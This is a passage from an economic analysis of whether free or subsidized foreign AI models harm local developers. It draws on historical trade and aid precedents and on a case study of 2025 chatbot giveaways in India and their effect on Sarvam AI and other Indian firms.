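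Subsidized AI could fall anywhere in this range. It is like the bed net where there is no local developer and closer to used clothing where there are several. Unlike clothing, it doesn't wear out, because the supplier keeps improving it.

### Facebook's Free Basics

The nearest digital precedent is Free Basics, through which Facebook and mobile operators let people open selected websites without paying for data (a practice called zero-rating). Free Basics reached Colombia in January 2015, on a single network, Tigo. The free sites included Facebook, Wikipedia, and government and charity pages on topics such as health and farming. The offer was worth a lot to poor users, because 100 megabytes of data a week would have taken more than 10 percent of the income of a Colombian living below the poverty line, according to *Access & Excess* (Sayer, 2018).

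People could still use a local news site or shopping app outside the Free Basics selection, but only if they paid for data. India's telecom regulator, TRAI, considered this a threat to new firms. Its *Prohibition of Discriminatory Tariffs for Data Services Regulations, 2016* (2016) barred operators from charging different prices for data based on content, with fines of 50,000 rupees a day, up to 5 million. Deccan Herald (2016) called the decision a major setback for Free Basics.

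India's telecom regulator, TRAI, argued that large companies could bargain their way into schemes offering free access to selected sites while small ones might be shut out, and that operators might favor their own services. Most Indians were not yet online, so whoever picked the free sites would shape their idea of the internet. Supporters said that free users would move on to paid plans. TRAI replied that people who couldn't afford data before using a free scheme would not be able to afford it afterwards.

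Mobile operators objected that there was no evidence of harm, and TRAI did not produce any. It answered that once such pricing had spread, it might be impossible to "quantify, measure or remedy" the consequences in the short to medium term. It also decided against judging each plan separately, partly because start-ups and charities couldn't afford to fight cases against well-funded companies. The rule still allowed cheaper access to emergency services and limited free data that people could use on the whole internet, so operators could subsidize access but not choose which websites benefited.

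The opposing argument was also not backed by measurements. Carew (2015), in *Zero Rating Kick Starting Internet Ecosystems in Developing Countries*, argued that free access to popular sites would bring more people onto data plans and leave them more data for exploring local content, raising demand for that content. This crowding-in argument is plausible. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, claimed that half of the people who first went online through Free Basics were paying for full access within 30 days, but none of the carriers that BuzzFeed News asked could confirm the figure. Even if it is right, some of those people would have started paying anyway.

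The program continued elsewhere after India banned it. By July 2019 it had reached 65 countries, 30 of them in Africa, according to Nothias (2020). He attributes the lack of resistance partly to Facebook's lower public profile and its courting of civil society groups. African activists were also busy with censorship and internet shutdowns. In September 2026 the program was still running in more than 55 countries, according to the Human Rights Research Center (2026), an advocacy group.

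Evidence on the effects is patchy. A survey of 8,000 people by the Alliance for Affordable Internet, which campaigns for cheaper access, suggested that only 12 percent of those using zero-rated services had never been online before using them. About 35 percent used them alongside paid plans or public Wi-Fi. Engadget's *Case study finds the drawbacks of Facebook's 'free' internet* reported that Facebook rejected the sample as unrepresentative. Sayer compared Colombian households inside and outside Tigo's coverage and found small, insignificant differences in spending, possibly because few people had used the service. Take-up was much higher in sub-Saharan Africa, according to Loper, who studied whether the program helped women win seats in parliament.

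There is even less evidence about local content. In 2017 Global Voices, an international network of writers and activists, tested the app in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya, Mexico, Pakistan and the Philippines. According to IFEX, a free-expression network, the testers found that no version adequately served the local population's languages, and that the app carried little local content but plenty of British and American corporate services. These findings do not show whether local sites lost readers. CIMA, which studies news media abroad, found little evidence that zero-rating alone had helped news outlets reach more people.

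None of this research counted the local apps or websites that closed, or never started, because of Free Basics, or those that gained customers from it. The harm could be greater with AI, because a local model developer can't join a rival's giveaway the way a local site could at least apply to join Free Basics. Free Basics reached African countries at different times, which let Loper estimate its effect on elections. A study could use the same comparison to estimate its effect on the number of new local apps.

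## When have cheap imports built local industry, and when has keeping them out?

The studies of Free Basics did not measure how much local producers made before and after the foreign service arrived. Trade economists have measured this for factories, both in a country that suddenly let foreign goods in and in countries that kept them out. Their results seem contradictory unless one separates imports of finished products from imports that local firms needed to make their own products.

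### India's tariff cuts

For decades India tried to make as much as possible at home, behind some of the most restrictive trade rules in Asia. In 1991 a foreign-exchange crisis pushed it into a loan program with the International Monetary Fund, and it opened up to trade. Average tariffs fell from more than 80 percent in 1990 to 39 percent by 1996. Goldberg, Khandelwal and colleagues (2010) studied whether easier access to foreign parts and materials led Indian manufacturers to introduce new products, in *Imported Intermediate Inputs and Domestic Product Growth*.

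As with used clothing in Africa, cause and effect could run the other way, since a company that decides for its own reasons to make radios will then import transistors. India is a useful case because the reform came as a surprise, so firms had no time to lobby, and the government cut the highest tariffs the most. Goldberg and colleagues checked that the industries whose inputs got the biggest cuts had not already been growing unusually fast or slowly. They ended the study in 1997 because later tariff changes did depend on how industries had been doing, which suggests that politics was influencing tariffs again.

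Goldberg and colleagues calculated each industry's input tariff, the average tariff on what it buys, weighted by how much it uses of each input. They also counted the products that 2,927 manufacturers made between 1989 and 1997. When an industry's input tariff fell by 10 percentage points, its firms' product ranges grew by 3.2 percent. Input tariffs fell by 24 points on average, which implies growth of 7.7 percent. Product ranges grew by 25 percent in total, so the researchers attribute 31 percent of that growth to lower input tariffs.

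New products accounted for about a quarter of the growth in Indian manufacturing output, so cheaper inputs explain roughly 8 percent of that growth through new products alone. Lower input tariffs were also associated with higher sales and, among firms that were already large, more spending on research.

About two-thirds of the growth in imported inputs came from goods that India had not imported before the reform. Goldberg and colleagues tried to separate the effect of these new inputs from that of lower prices for inputs India already imported, and the new inputs seem to have mattered more. This finding is less certain than the rest of the study because neither effect was statistically significant in the main version of the test that included both. The estimate for new inputs stayed about the same size in other versions, though, and was significant in some.

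This suggests that a company building a clinical service on a foreign model may create more new products if it gains a new ability, such as transcribing a patient's speech, than if it gets a discount on something it already uses.

The reform also exposed Indian makers of parts and materials to foreign competition, much as subsidized foreign AI exposes local model developers. Cutting the tariff on a firm's own product had no significant effect on how many products the firm made, and very few firms dropped any. But a steelmaker could have kept its whole range and sold less of everything, which a count of products would miss. The data also cover mostly large companies and are poorly suited to tracking firms that open or close, so they provide little evidence about start-ups, which is what most local AI developers are.

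The Indian firms that gained had advantages that an AI start-up may lack. Many had developed under the old tariffs, so they already had factories, engineers and customers when the new inputs arrived. They could also expect the inputs to stay available, because India itself had cut the tariffs. A foreign AI supplier, by contrast, can withdraw its usage credits.

### French cotton behind Napoleon's blockade

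The best evidence that keeping imports out can build an industry comes from the Napoleonic blockade. In 1790 France had an estimated 900 spinning jennies, early machines that spun many threads at once, while Britain had 18,000. The French had blueprints, industrial spies and some hired British mechanics, but little experience of running the machines. That experience was hard to get because Britain banned the export of spinning machinery and the emigration of skilled workers until 1843. When the blockade began, French machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as British yarn did in London.

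The wars of 1803 to 1815 disrupted trade between Britain and France, and in 1806 Napoleon banned British goods from the Continent. Smugglers could still supply southern France much as traders had before, because Britain controlled the Mediterranean and Spain rose against the French in 1808. But northern France, which had been closest to Britain, now received British goods by longer routes through Sweden, Germany or Spain. Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, used this accident to compare French regions with more and less protection from British yarn.

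In her 2015 draft, Juhász reconstructed trade routes from a shipping newspaper and calculated the effective distance from London to each French department (an administrative district), counting a kilometer by sea as 0.15 kilometers by land. The average distance rose from 379 to 1,055 kilometers. Longer routes made British yarn more expensive, so they worked like a tariff that varied by region for reasons unrelated to cotton.

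The number of cotton spindles in the French Empire rose from 380,000 in 1803 to about 1.4 million in 1812, while the Napoleonic Wars disrupted trade with Britain. Most of the growth was in the north. Juhász estimated that spinning capacity per person grew more in a department at the 75th percentile of trade disruption than in one at the 25th, by about as much as the average department's entire capacity in 1812. She found no such pattern in wool spinning or leather tanning, which traded less with Britain and had no new machines to learn. This makes it less likely that the north was simply doing better in every industry.

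The effect lasted after protection ended. Each extra spindle a department had in 1812 because of the blockade went with about three extra spindles in 1840 and five or six in 1887. Industry in these departments also produced more per inhabitant into the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later.

Some of the north's gain may have come at the south's expense. Departments near the Spanish border lost capacity, and their modern mills went bankrupt while British yarn kept coming in. Because comparing regions can't show how much of the national increase the blockade caused, Juhász also looked at French cotton exports, which grew substantially after the wars, even relative to Britain's.

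France kept tariffs on British cotton after 1815, so its mills did not have to compete at world prices, and they never caught up with Britain's in this period. *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument* (2016), by the anonymous economic history blogger Pseudoerasmus, quotes historians who found that in the late 1850s a French cotton spinner still produced only about 40 percent as much as a British one. French yarn and cloth cost about 25 percent more, even though French wages were more than a third lower.

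Buyers also paid for the protection. In one northern department, a common yarn cost two to three times as much during the blockade as it had in London beforehand, partly because raw cotton had become more expensive. Juhász did not set out to compare such costs with the later gains, so her results don't show whether the protection would have passed Bastable's test.

In AI, as in cotton spinning, people learn much of the work only by doing it, not from blueprints or published papers. Juhász warned against using her result to argue for protection today, according to the American Economic Association's *Testing the infant-industry argument* (2018). Multinational firms can now move technology and people around the world much more easily, so a poor country may be able to catch up faster without protection.

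Starting a spinning firm was also cheap. An early jenny cost about seven times a spinner's weekly wage, and most of the growth Juhász could trace in the first years came from new firms. Training a national-language model costs far more, so keeping foreign models out might bring in one or two developers, compared with the dozens of mills the blockade brought in.

### Brazil's protected computers

From 1977, Brazil's military government reserved the small-computer market for Brazilian companies. Luzio's dissertation, *The Brazilian Microcomputer Industry*, notes that England, Germany, India, Japan and Korea also protected their computer makers. Brazil went further by practically ruling out imports and foreign investment across a wide range of products. Brazilian firms responded by copying IBM and Apple machines.

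Luzio and Greenstein (1995), in *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry*, estimated what protection cost Brazilian computer buyers. Because computers improve too quickly for average prices to be a fair comparison, they collected newspaper price lists covering 513 Brazilian models between 1984 and 1992 and worked out how much each feature, such as memory or disk space, added to the price. They then used a similar study of American computers to estimate what an equivalent machine would have cost in the United States.

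Luzio and Greenstein estimated in a 1993 draft that a Brazilian computer cost 70 to 100 percent more than a similar one abroad. Their yearly figures imply that the premium fell from 87 percent in 1984 to 27 percent in 1988, but Brazil's government was manipulating the exchange rate in some of those years, which distorts the comparison. Brazil was usually three to five years behind in what buyers got for their money. They estimated buyers' losses at a third of spending on Brazilian microcomputers in the draft, and at about 20 percent in the published version. They thought their method understated the harm because it ignored what other industries lost by using worse computers.

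Brazil's protected computer makers did learn. Between 1984 and 1990, the price of a Brazilian computer of given quality fell by about 17 percent a year. But foreign computer makers were improving at least as fast, so Brazil never closed the gap. Protection works best when the leading firms improve slowly enough for newcomers to catch up, and today's leading AI developers are improving even faster than foreign computer makers did then.

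Brazil's government also made it harder for its computer makers to compete by requiring them to buy local parts. Transistors, capacitors and picture tubes cost two to five times as much in Brazil as abroad, and imported chips were expensive to obtain. India's manufacturers expanded when foreign parts became available, but Brazil denied such parts to the firms it was trying to help. French spinners had been somewhat better off because they could still import raw cotton during the blockade, though at a higher price.

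Protection did secure customers. Large companies and government offices were easy targets for raids, so they couldn't risk buying smuggled machines. This gave the Brazilian firms anchor buyers, large customers whose steady orders keep a new supplier in business. Smaller buyers turned to smuggled machines, which by some estimates made up 65 percent of the market by 1991.

Fernando Collor, who became president in 1990, promised to end the protection by the end of 1992. Domestic firms cut prices sharply and closed inefficient product lines, and the survivors came much closer to international standards. From then on, quality-adjusted prices fell by about 15 percent a quarter. Many engineers lost their jobs, and those who stayed eventually became sales representatives for joint ventures with foreign companies.

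This evidence leaves out some possible benefits of protection. Luzio and Greenstein had no cost data to calculate the companies' gains, and they did not track the engineers who left. If many of those engineers later founded software firms or ran banks' computer systems, protection trained people whose later work isn't reflected in computer prices. Brazil also had no unprotected region to use as a comparison, as Juhász had in southern France.

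Local AI developers have an advantage over the Brazilian computer makers because they can build on foreign open-weight models. A government that copied Brazil's whole policy, and required local firms to use only local models and chips, would take that advantage away. It would also struggle to enforce the rule, since it is easier to get around a ban on a foreign web service than to smuggle in a computer.

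### Seeds bred for other places

Like an AI model, a new crop variety is expensive to develop and cheap to copy. It also works better in some places than others. Maize that resists Iowa's insects may do badly in Kenya, where different insects eat it. Rich countries pay for much of the world's crop research, so farm technology is probably the closest parallel to advanced foreign technology that needs local adaptation.

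Economists have suspected since the 1960s that technology made for rich countries often suits poor ones badly. In *Inappropriate Technology*, Moscona and Sastry (2022) tested this idea using the pests and pathogens that attack particular crops. Moscona (2023) gives the patent counts, made by matching agricultural patents worldwide to the pests they target.

| Pest or pathogen | Patents worldwide, per pest |
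|---|---|
| Present in the United States | 57.2 |
| Absent from the United States | 11.1 |
| Found only in the United States | 42.1 |
| Found only in India | 1.9 |
| Found only in Brazil | 1.0 |

Inventors mostly work on the problems around them. The average country's inventors hold 1.7 patents for each pest that is present there and 0.1 for each one that isn't. Patent counts may understate research in poorer countries, where public institutes do much of the crop breeding and often give the seed away, but that could hardly explain a gap this large.

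Moscona and Sastry then asked whether varieties bred in one country spread to others. They found that fewer varieties of a crop moved between two countries when the crop's pests differed more between them. Because two countries may share most of their wheat pests but few of their maize pests, comparing crops within the same pair of countries helps separate the effect of pests from that of general ties such as trade or a common language.

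This finding suggests both an opportunity and a risk for local AI capacity. A fungus unfamiliar to foreign researchers leaves work for a local plant breeder, just as a language neglected abroad leaves work for a local AI developer. But if the local breeder closes, nobody abroad is likely to solve the problem, because few paying customers there have it. Harvard University's *Who Benefits from Technological Progress* describes the result as a source of global inequality, since frontier progress can greatly raise output in some places while doing little or nothing for others.

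AI models adapt more easily than seeds. A plant variety is bred to resist particular pests, while one general-purpose model can serve many countries and be trained on another language without becoming useless to the rest. Alibaba may exaggerate how many languages its Qwen3 models cover, but no single type of maize suits a comparable range of places. The gaps that foreign developers leave for local ones will therefore probably close faster in AI than in seeds.

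Since the 1960s, donors have tried to fill the gap in crop research by funding international centers, such as the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines, which breed varieties for poorer countries and share them with national breeding programs. This could hurt the national programs, because if a center's rice grows well without local adaptation, a finance ministry may decide that it no longer needs its own breeders. But it could also help them by making each breeder more useful. Suppose a national program needs ten years to breed a high-yielding rice that resists a local disease. If a center supplies a high-yielding rice, the program may need only three years to cross it with a resistant local plant.

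Moscona and Sastry's results suggest the helpful effect is likely where local pests are unusual, because the center's seed needs further work to suit those places. But they studied how varieties spread, not what governments spent on breeding.

A variety's family tree can show that national breeders used a center's plants, but not what they would have bred without them. Similarly, the number of models derived from Alibaba's doesn't show what developers would have built without them.

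### Vaccines, and paying for local production

Africa imports more than 99 percent of the vaccines it uses, according to allAfrica's *Biovac's Cholera Vaccine Test for Africa's Self-Reliance* (2026). Many come through Gavi, an alliance that uses donors' money to help poorer countries buy vaccines, mostly through large tenders run by UNICEF. Buying in bulk gets more children vaccinated for the same money. In October 2026 Gavi announced a deal that will cut the price of one malaria vaccine by about 40 percent and save around $50 million between 2027 and 2029.

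Large tenders also favor companies that already make vaccines in large quantities, many of them in India, because these companies can spread the cost of a factory over more doses than a newcomer can. allAfrica's *Gavi Signs Agreement With Serum Institute of India to Secure Rapid Access* (2026) reports an advance commitment to buy up to 1.5 million doses of a vaccine against the Bundibugyo type of Ebola.

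Gavi didn't necessarily crowd out African vaccine manufacturers. There were few to begin with, and without Gavi many governments would probably have bought fewer vaccines, not African ones. The shortage of manufacturers also meant that Gavi couldn't buy locally, as some food donors did.

In June 2024, Gavi launched the African Vaccine Manufacturing Accelerator (AVMA), a ten-year program that pays to help local production begin. The plan was for up to $1 billion, and donors have since pledged almost $1.2 billion. Gavi says the program aims to "level the playing field" for vaccines made in Africa. The African Union wants the continent to make 60 percent of its own vaccines by 2040.

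AVMA pays only for results. A manufacturer gets a lump sum when the World Health Organization (WHO) approves its vaccine for purchase by UN agencies, a step called prequalification, and then a payment for every dose it delivers under a UNICEF tender. Gavi's *AVMA+ Addendum to Key Terms* (2026) sets out higher rates for companies that make the active ingredient than for those that only put imported ingredient into vials.

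| What the company does in Africa | Lump sum | Per dose |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the ingredient with a fast-response technology (mRNA or viral vector) | $25 million | $0.50 |
| Makes the ingredient of another priority vaccine, such as cholera or malaria | $20 million | $0.50 |
| Makes the ingredient of any other vaccine Gavi supports | None | $0.40 |
| Only fills vials with a priority vaccine | $10 million | $0.30 |
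| Only fills vials with any other vaccine Gavi supports | None | $0.30 |

Suppose a company delivers 20 million doses of cholera vaccine a year for five years. If it makes the ingredient, it earns $20 million plus 50 cents on each of 100 million doses, or $70 million in total. If it only fills vials, it earns at most $40 million, and less if the vials are large, because the payment for filling can't exceed $1 a vial. With ten-dose vials, it would earn 10 cents a dose and $20 million in total.

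No company can receive more than $250 million, or more than $50 million for filling vials alone. No single type of vaccine can receive more than $300 million. The published terms depend on where the work is done and don't require African owners, so a foreign company with a factory in Africa could qualify.

By December 2025, 18 manufacturers had submitted expressions of interest, compared with a target of five, according to Gavi's *African Vaccine Manufacturing Accelerator (AVMA)* (2025). Companies had 13 agreements under way to transfer vaccine technology to Africa, and development banks had committed about $3 billion. In one signed deal, Egypt's EVA Pharma will work with one French and two Belgian companies (ReliefWeb, 2025). South Africa's Biovac is using a $15 million loan to help build a plant that should be ready by 2028 and produce cholera vaccine first (Burger, 2026, *AfDB provides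 $15m to Biovac for new multi-vaccine production facility*).

These are signs of interest more than of production. An expression of interest commits a company to little, and some of the investment might have come without AVMA. Gavi expected only three African manufacturers to reach prequalification within five years. Companies also change their plans. Moderna was rethinking a $500 million vaccine plant around the time AVMA launched, according to Fierce Pharma's *African vaccine manufacturing initiative aims to provide $1B to local firms*.

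AVMA had not yet paid any manufacturer in July 2026, two years after its launch. Semafor's *Africa's vaccine sovereignty goal is set for its biggest hurdle* (2026) reported that Gavi expected the first payments in the second half of the year. Gavi blamed regulatory and technical delays for most of the wait. It had also scaled back plans to buy certain vaccines, which reduced demand and pushed down prices. AVMA's per-dose payments are worth little to a company that can't sell many doses, so these cuts weakened the incentive Gavi was offering new manufacturers.

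In May 2026 Gavi (2026) proposed spending $189 million of the extra pledges on this problem. Most of the money would buy up to 70 million doses from new African manufacturers, and Gavi would pay its whole share of the price without drawing on countries' normal vaccine budgets. Another $50 million would go to African and international health agencies to reduce risks to the scheme, such as slow approvals.

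The vaccine market is like the health ministry's choice between a free foreign model and a local one. In both cases, a single large buyer can decide whether a local producer survives, and the foreign product is cheaper for reasons that have little to do with local effort. Two of AVMA's rules would be hard to copy for AI. The lump sum depends on WHO approval, and AI has no test as authoritative for showing that a medical chatbot is good enough to pay for. And a cholera vaccine approved in 2028 may still be selling ten years later, while a language model that passes a test in 2028 will probably be out of date before the ministry has finished paying for it.

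## What has cheap foreign AI done to local model developers?

India is the best place to look for an answer because it has companies that train their own language models, and because American companies offered free access to paid chatbot plans to several hundred million people there in less than four months of 2025. The most prominent Indian developer, Sarvam AI, complained about the giveaways in the same year that it raised far more money than any Indian rival.

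### The offers

The mobile operator Airtel went first, announcing on July 17, 2025 that all 360 million of its customers could have a free year of Perplexity Pro, the paid version of an American AI search engine (Airtel, 2025). Around the same time, Google made its paid Gemini plan free for Indian students (Inc42, *Jio Moment In AI Race?*). In August, OpenAI launched a cheap plan for India called ChatGPT Go. It cost $4 to $5 a month, according to Outlook Business' *AI Giants' India Push*, while OpenAI's main consumer plan in the United States cost $20.

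By early November Go was free too, and Google had struck a deal with Jio, Airtel's larger rival. Reliance Industries' *Reliance and Google Partner to Accelerate India's AI Revolution* (2025) estimates the deal's value at 35,100 rupees per user. The offer would start with customers aged 18 to 25 and then extend to everyone on Jio's unlimited 5G plans, according to Google executives Woodward and Ben-Yair in *Partnering with Reliance to bring the best of Google AI* (2025).

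| Offer | Start | Normal price | Free for | Who could get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Pro | July 17, 2025 | 17,000 rupees a year (about $200) | 12 months | Airtel customers |
| Gemini's paid plan | Mid-2025 | 19,500 rupees a year (about $220) | 12 months | Students |
| Google AI Pro | October 30, 2025 | 35,100 rupees for the whole period (about $400) | 18 months | Jio customers on unlimited 5G plans |
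| ChatGPT Go | November 4, 2025 | 399 rupees a month (about $4.50) | 12 months | Anyone in India who signed up |

The basic versions of ChatGPT and Gemini were already free before these offers. Indian developers selling chatbots to consumers therefore had free competitors even before July 2025, but after that they had to compete with better free products.

### When the free year ran out

Only Perplexity's offer is old enough to show much. Airtel customers could sign up until January 16, 2026, and each kept the plan for 12 months. Begeek's *En Inde, le pari fou de Perplexity commence enfin à payer* (2026) gives estimates by Sensor Tower and Appfigures, two firms that track app use. Perplexity averaged about 2.6 million monthly users in India in the first half of 2025 and peaked at 22 million that October. In July 2026, six months after sign-ups closed, it still had about 14 million. New downloads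 had fallen by more than 90 percent.

Perplexity's income from the app in India rose from about $70,000 in December 2025 to $156,000 in July 2026. The July figure is roughly one cent per active user. If it all came from people paying full price, there were around 10,000 of them, or fewer than one in a thousand users. But most people who took the free year still had it in July, and the last free plans don't expire until January 2027. The plans also renewed automatically, so some of the new income may have come from people who forgot to cancel, and Sensor Tower can't distinguish them from willing customers.

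The first free ChatGPT Go plans ended on November 4, 2026 (Business Today, *Your free ChatGPT Go year may end soon*, 2026). They renew at 399 rupees a month unless the user cancels (Business Today, *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro*, 2026), and it is too early to know how many have cancelled. OpenAI has reportedly offered three months at 99 rupees a month to some users who try to cancel. The offer may appear after a user complains about the price and names Gemini as the alternative (Kanchwala, *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99*, 2026). In August, OpenAI announced that it would show ads to Indian users of the free and Go plans (Prokerala, *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*).

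So far this is closer to Catherine Tucker's expectation that advertising would pay for much of the service than to the later price rise that worries economists. Google's offer through Jio runs until at least the end of April 2027, and OpenAI would find it hard to charge more while Gemini is free. That is good for Indian users but worse for local developers who hoped to sell chatbots to consumers once the free period ended.

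### Raghavan's complaint

In February 2026 Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam, told Business Today that spending billions on something and then offering it for free "would be considered dumping" in any other industry. He wanted a policy response. Sarvam had spent about $25 million to $30 million on its models. Raghavan said a start-up like his could hardly compete for consumers when the best foreign models were free.

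A rough calculation supports him. Suppose a local chatbot costs one cent an answer to run and a subscriber asks ten questions a day, so each subscriber costs $3 a month to serve. If the developer can charge the normal price of ChatGPT Go, it keeps about $1.50 a month per subscriber, and with a million subscribers it would recover what Sarvam has spent on models in about a year and a half. If it has to match 99 rupees, a little over a dollar, it loses almost $2 a month on each subscriber and never recovers that spending.

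Raghavan also argued that without large-scale use, Indian models won't improve fast enough to stay competitive. He therefore asked the central and state governments to be a "buyer of first resort."

### Is a free chatbot dumped?

Under World Trade Organization rules, a company dumps a product by exporting it for less than its normal value, usually the price it charges at home. The importing country can add a duty to close the gap, but only after its investigators show that the dumped imports are causing material injury to a domestic industry.

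Comparing prices in India with those in the United States gives Raghavan's argument little support. The basic version of ChatGPT is free in both countries. Perplexity made similar offers to owners of Samsung Galaxy phones in the United States and to students around the world, according to Scroll. ChatGPT Go fits the argument better, because OpenAI designed it for India and then gave it away there. But its limits are lower than those of the $20 plan, so it isn't the same product.

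If a company also sells below cost at home, investigators can calculate a normal value from its costs plus a reasonable profit. A price of zero is below cost however they divide up the cost of training. OpenAI could reply that advertisers now pay for part of the service, and nobody has settled how investigators should count that revenue.

The bigger problem is that anti-dumping rules cover only goods. Customs officers collect the duties at the border, and chatbots don't pass through customs. The WTO's agreement on services has no anti-dumping rules. India could write its own, but a charge on free chatbots would fall first on the students who use them.

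Competition law is the other possibility. In India, it bars a dominant company from pricing below cost to drive out rivals. In 2017 Airtel complained to the Competition Commission that Jio's free launch was predatory, but the Commission dismissed the complaint because it didn't consider Jio dominant. An AI case would probably fail for the same reason, since several foreign companies are giving their products away. By May 2026 ChatGPT had 330 million monthly users in India and Gemini had 229 million, according to Dhruvaraj (2026), in *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?*.

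Raghavan's definition is also too wide, because it covers Sarvam itself, which spent money training two models and then published them for anyone to download. The difference is that people who download Sarvam's models pay to run them, while OpenAI and Google pay to run theirs, so the objection is to free service and not to free models.

The economic complaint could be right whatever the law says. An anti-dumping investigator would have to show that the free offers made Indian developers worse off, and Raghavan offered no figures on that.

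### Selling to businesses instead

Some Indian founders expected the giveaways to do little harm. Ankush Sabharwal, founder of CoRover, the company behind the Indian model BharatGPT, told Inc42 that consumer discounts were unlikely to affect Indian model developers because their customers are mostly businesses, which want to keep their data on their own premises. He later said in Analytics India Magazine's *The Heavy Price of Free AI in India* that there could be some short-term effects on start-ups.

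Sabharwal's argument is a good answer to free ChatGPT plans but a poor one to open-weight models, because a bank that won't send customer records to OpenAI can run Alibaba's Qwen on its own servers. He thought businesses would have privacy concerns about open models too. I expect those to be smaller than their concerns about a foreign company's servers, since a model on the bank's own machines sends nothing abroad. Big American companies can also reach business customers. As part of the Jio deal, Reliance will promote Google's Gemini Enterprise to Indian organizations.

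Beerud Sheth, who founded the messaging company Gupshup, saw the discounts as a benefit because start-ups can build on foreign models knowing that many users already understand such tools. This is the input channel, and the Jio deal also works partly through it by giving Indian organizations more access to Google's AI chips. Ganesh Gopalan of Gnani, a speech-recognition company, thought the real value was in products for particular industries.

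Each of these people has an interest in the answer. A founder who sells to banks doesn't want investors to think ChatGPT will ruin his business, and a founder seeking government orders has reason to describe the threat as serious. None of them said how many customers they had lost or gained.

The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia raised a different worry with Analytics India Magazine, that telecom companies now choose many people's first AI assistant. If Gemini comes with a Jio plan, few customers will look for anything else. A free Indian chatbot as good as Gemini would still struggle to reach people without a deal like Google's. The TRAI rule that blocked Free Basics probably doesn't apply to these deals, because a free subscription bundled with a phone plan doesn't change the price of data.

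### Sarvam's year

Sarvam took the route that Sabharwal described. It sells speech recognition, translation, document processing and voice agents in 22 Indian languages, mostly to companies and public bodies. The agency that runs Aadhaar, India's national identity system, uses Sarvam's technology for voice services in ten languages. The insurer SBI Life is rolling out Sarvam's voice agents to 80 million customers. Dhruvaraj reports that Sarvam's systems transcribe more than 500,000 hours of audio a month. The company therefore gets some of the practice that Raghavan feared losing.

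Its revenue rose from 15 million rupees in the year to March 2025 to 451 million rupees (about $5 million) in the year to March 2026. All four giveaways began during that second year. Thirtyfold growth is easier from a tiny base, and revenue could have grown more without the giveaways. Still, the increase shows that free foreign chatbots don't necessarily leave an Indian developer with nothing to sell.

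Indians spent about 1.13 billion rupees on the ChatGPT app from April to June 2026, two and a half times Sarvam's revenue for the whole previous year.

Investors became much keener on Sarvam, an Indian AI model developer. CNA's *Indian AI model developer Sarvam raises US$234 million* (2026) reported that the company raised that sum in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 billion. HCLTech, an Indian IT services company, supplied $150 million of it and plans to develop models with Sarvam for its own clients worldwide. Nvidia, whose chips Sarvam uses, added $75 million later. The valuation is about 300 times Sarvam's annual revenue, so investors are paying for what they think the company will become.

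Companies building AI for Indian languages raised $399 million in 2026 through late October, according to figures from the data firm Tracxn in Das (2026), *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports*. That is about 60 percent of what they had raised since October 2021. Sarvam received $345 million of the 2026 funding. The others raised $54 million in seven rounds, compared with $23 million in nine rounds the year before.

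Funding for local AI therefore grew after the giveaways, even excluding Sarvam. Tracxn credits part of the interest in sovereign AI (national control over the AI a country relies on) to a US export-control order on Anthropic's models, issued on June 12. The order can't explain Sarvam's big round, which the company announced three days later and must have been negotiating for some time, but it may explain some of the later funding. If fear of losing foreign AI attracts investors, then foreign AI is encouraging some local development.

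The concentration of funding in Sarvam is a weakness. Gnani, which has trained its speech recognition on a decade of Indian call-center recordings, raised $4.2 million in July. India could end up with one well-funded model developer and several small firms. If Sarvam then fails or sells itself to a foreign company, most of this money will have produced very little that remains Indian-owned.

### Public money on the local side

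The Indian government subsidizes local models too. In March 2024 the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with about 104 billion rupees ($1.2 billion) over five years. The mission rents AI chips to start-ups and researchers at reduced rates, and had more than 38,000 available by the end of 2025. It has also chosen 12 organizations to build Indian foundation models.

Sarvam is one of the 12, with support worth 2.47 billion rupees (about $27 million) in money and computing, according to PIB's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), a government publication. That is about as much as Raghavan says the company spent on its models. The two figures may not cover the same work, and Sarvam may not have used all its support by February. But the Indian public seems to have paid for a large part of Sarvam's models, so both they and their foreign competitors are subsidized, with far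 more going to the foreign ones.

This also makes it harder to tell what effect the giveaways had. A study might find no fall in Indian model building after 2025 only because the government had stepped in. In that case, some of the harm would be the money the government spent to keep local developers going, which it could have spent on something else.

### Free rivals, or too little money and too few chips?

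Raghavan complained both that foreign models are free and that foreign companies have spent tens of billions of dollars while his has spent about $30 million. Even if every foreign chatbot in India had cost 399 rupees a month, Sarvam's would still have been weaker at most things, and most people would still have chosen a foreign one.

The market that the 2025 giveaways took over was also small. Sensor Tower estimates that Indians spent only $8 million on ChatGPT subscriptions from 2023 to mid-2025. A local company that had won all of those customers would have earned around $3 million a year, much less than it costs to train a competitive model. That is a rough upper limit on what the offers cost local developers at the start. Free AI may have cost them more altogether, because Indians might have spent more if the basic version of ChatGPT had never been free. Spending has also grown a great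 deal since.

Bhavish Aggarwal, who founded the ride-hailing company Ola, started Krutrim to build Indian models. Investors valued it at $1 billion in January 2024, more than two years before Sarvam reached that level. Around July 2025, Indian newspapers reported that Krutrim was cutting more than 100 jobs, many held by linguists who worked on its language data. The giveaways can't have caused those cuts, because Perplexity's offer had barely begun and ChatGPT Go wasn't yet free. Krutrim also had money. Its trouble may have come from the free basic chatbots, or from products that customers didn't want.

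Chips are a clearer constraint. Sarvam has access to about 2,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and wants 10,000. It will spend part of its new funding on computing, according to IANS's *Sarvam AI turns unicorn after raising $234 million in Series B round* (2026). Engineering skill looks less scarce, at least at the top, since Sarvam's engineers trained a 105-billion-parameter model from scratch on a small budget.

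These causes overlap. Investors fund companies that can expect to sell something, so free rivals can make capital scarce. They evidently didn't make it scarce for Sarvam, or something else outweighed their effect. It is much harder to tell whether they did so for the smaller companies, which raised $54 million among them.

I think the giveaways closed the consumer market to Indian developers who were already unlikely to win it, and that the lack of capital and chips limited what they could build more than the giveaways did. Sarvam's plans may test this. It wants to launch a trillion-parameter model within about six months of October 2026, and it is aiming at coding and cybersecurity, where foreign models are strongest and knowledge of Indian languages helps least.

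### Building on other people's models

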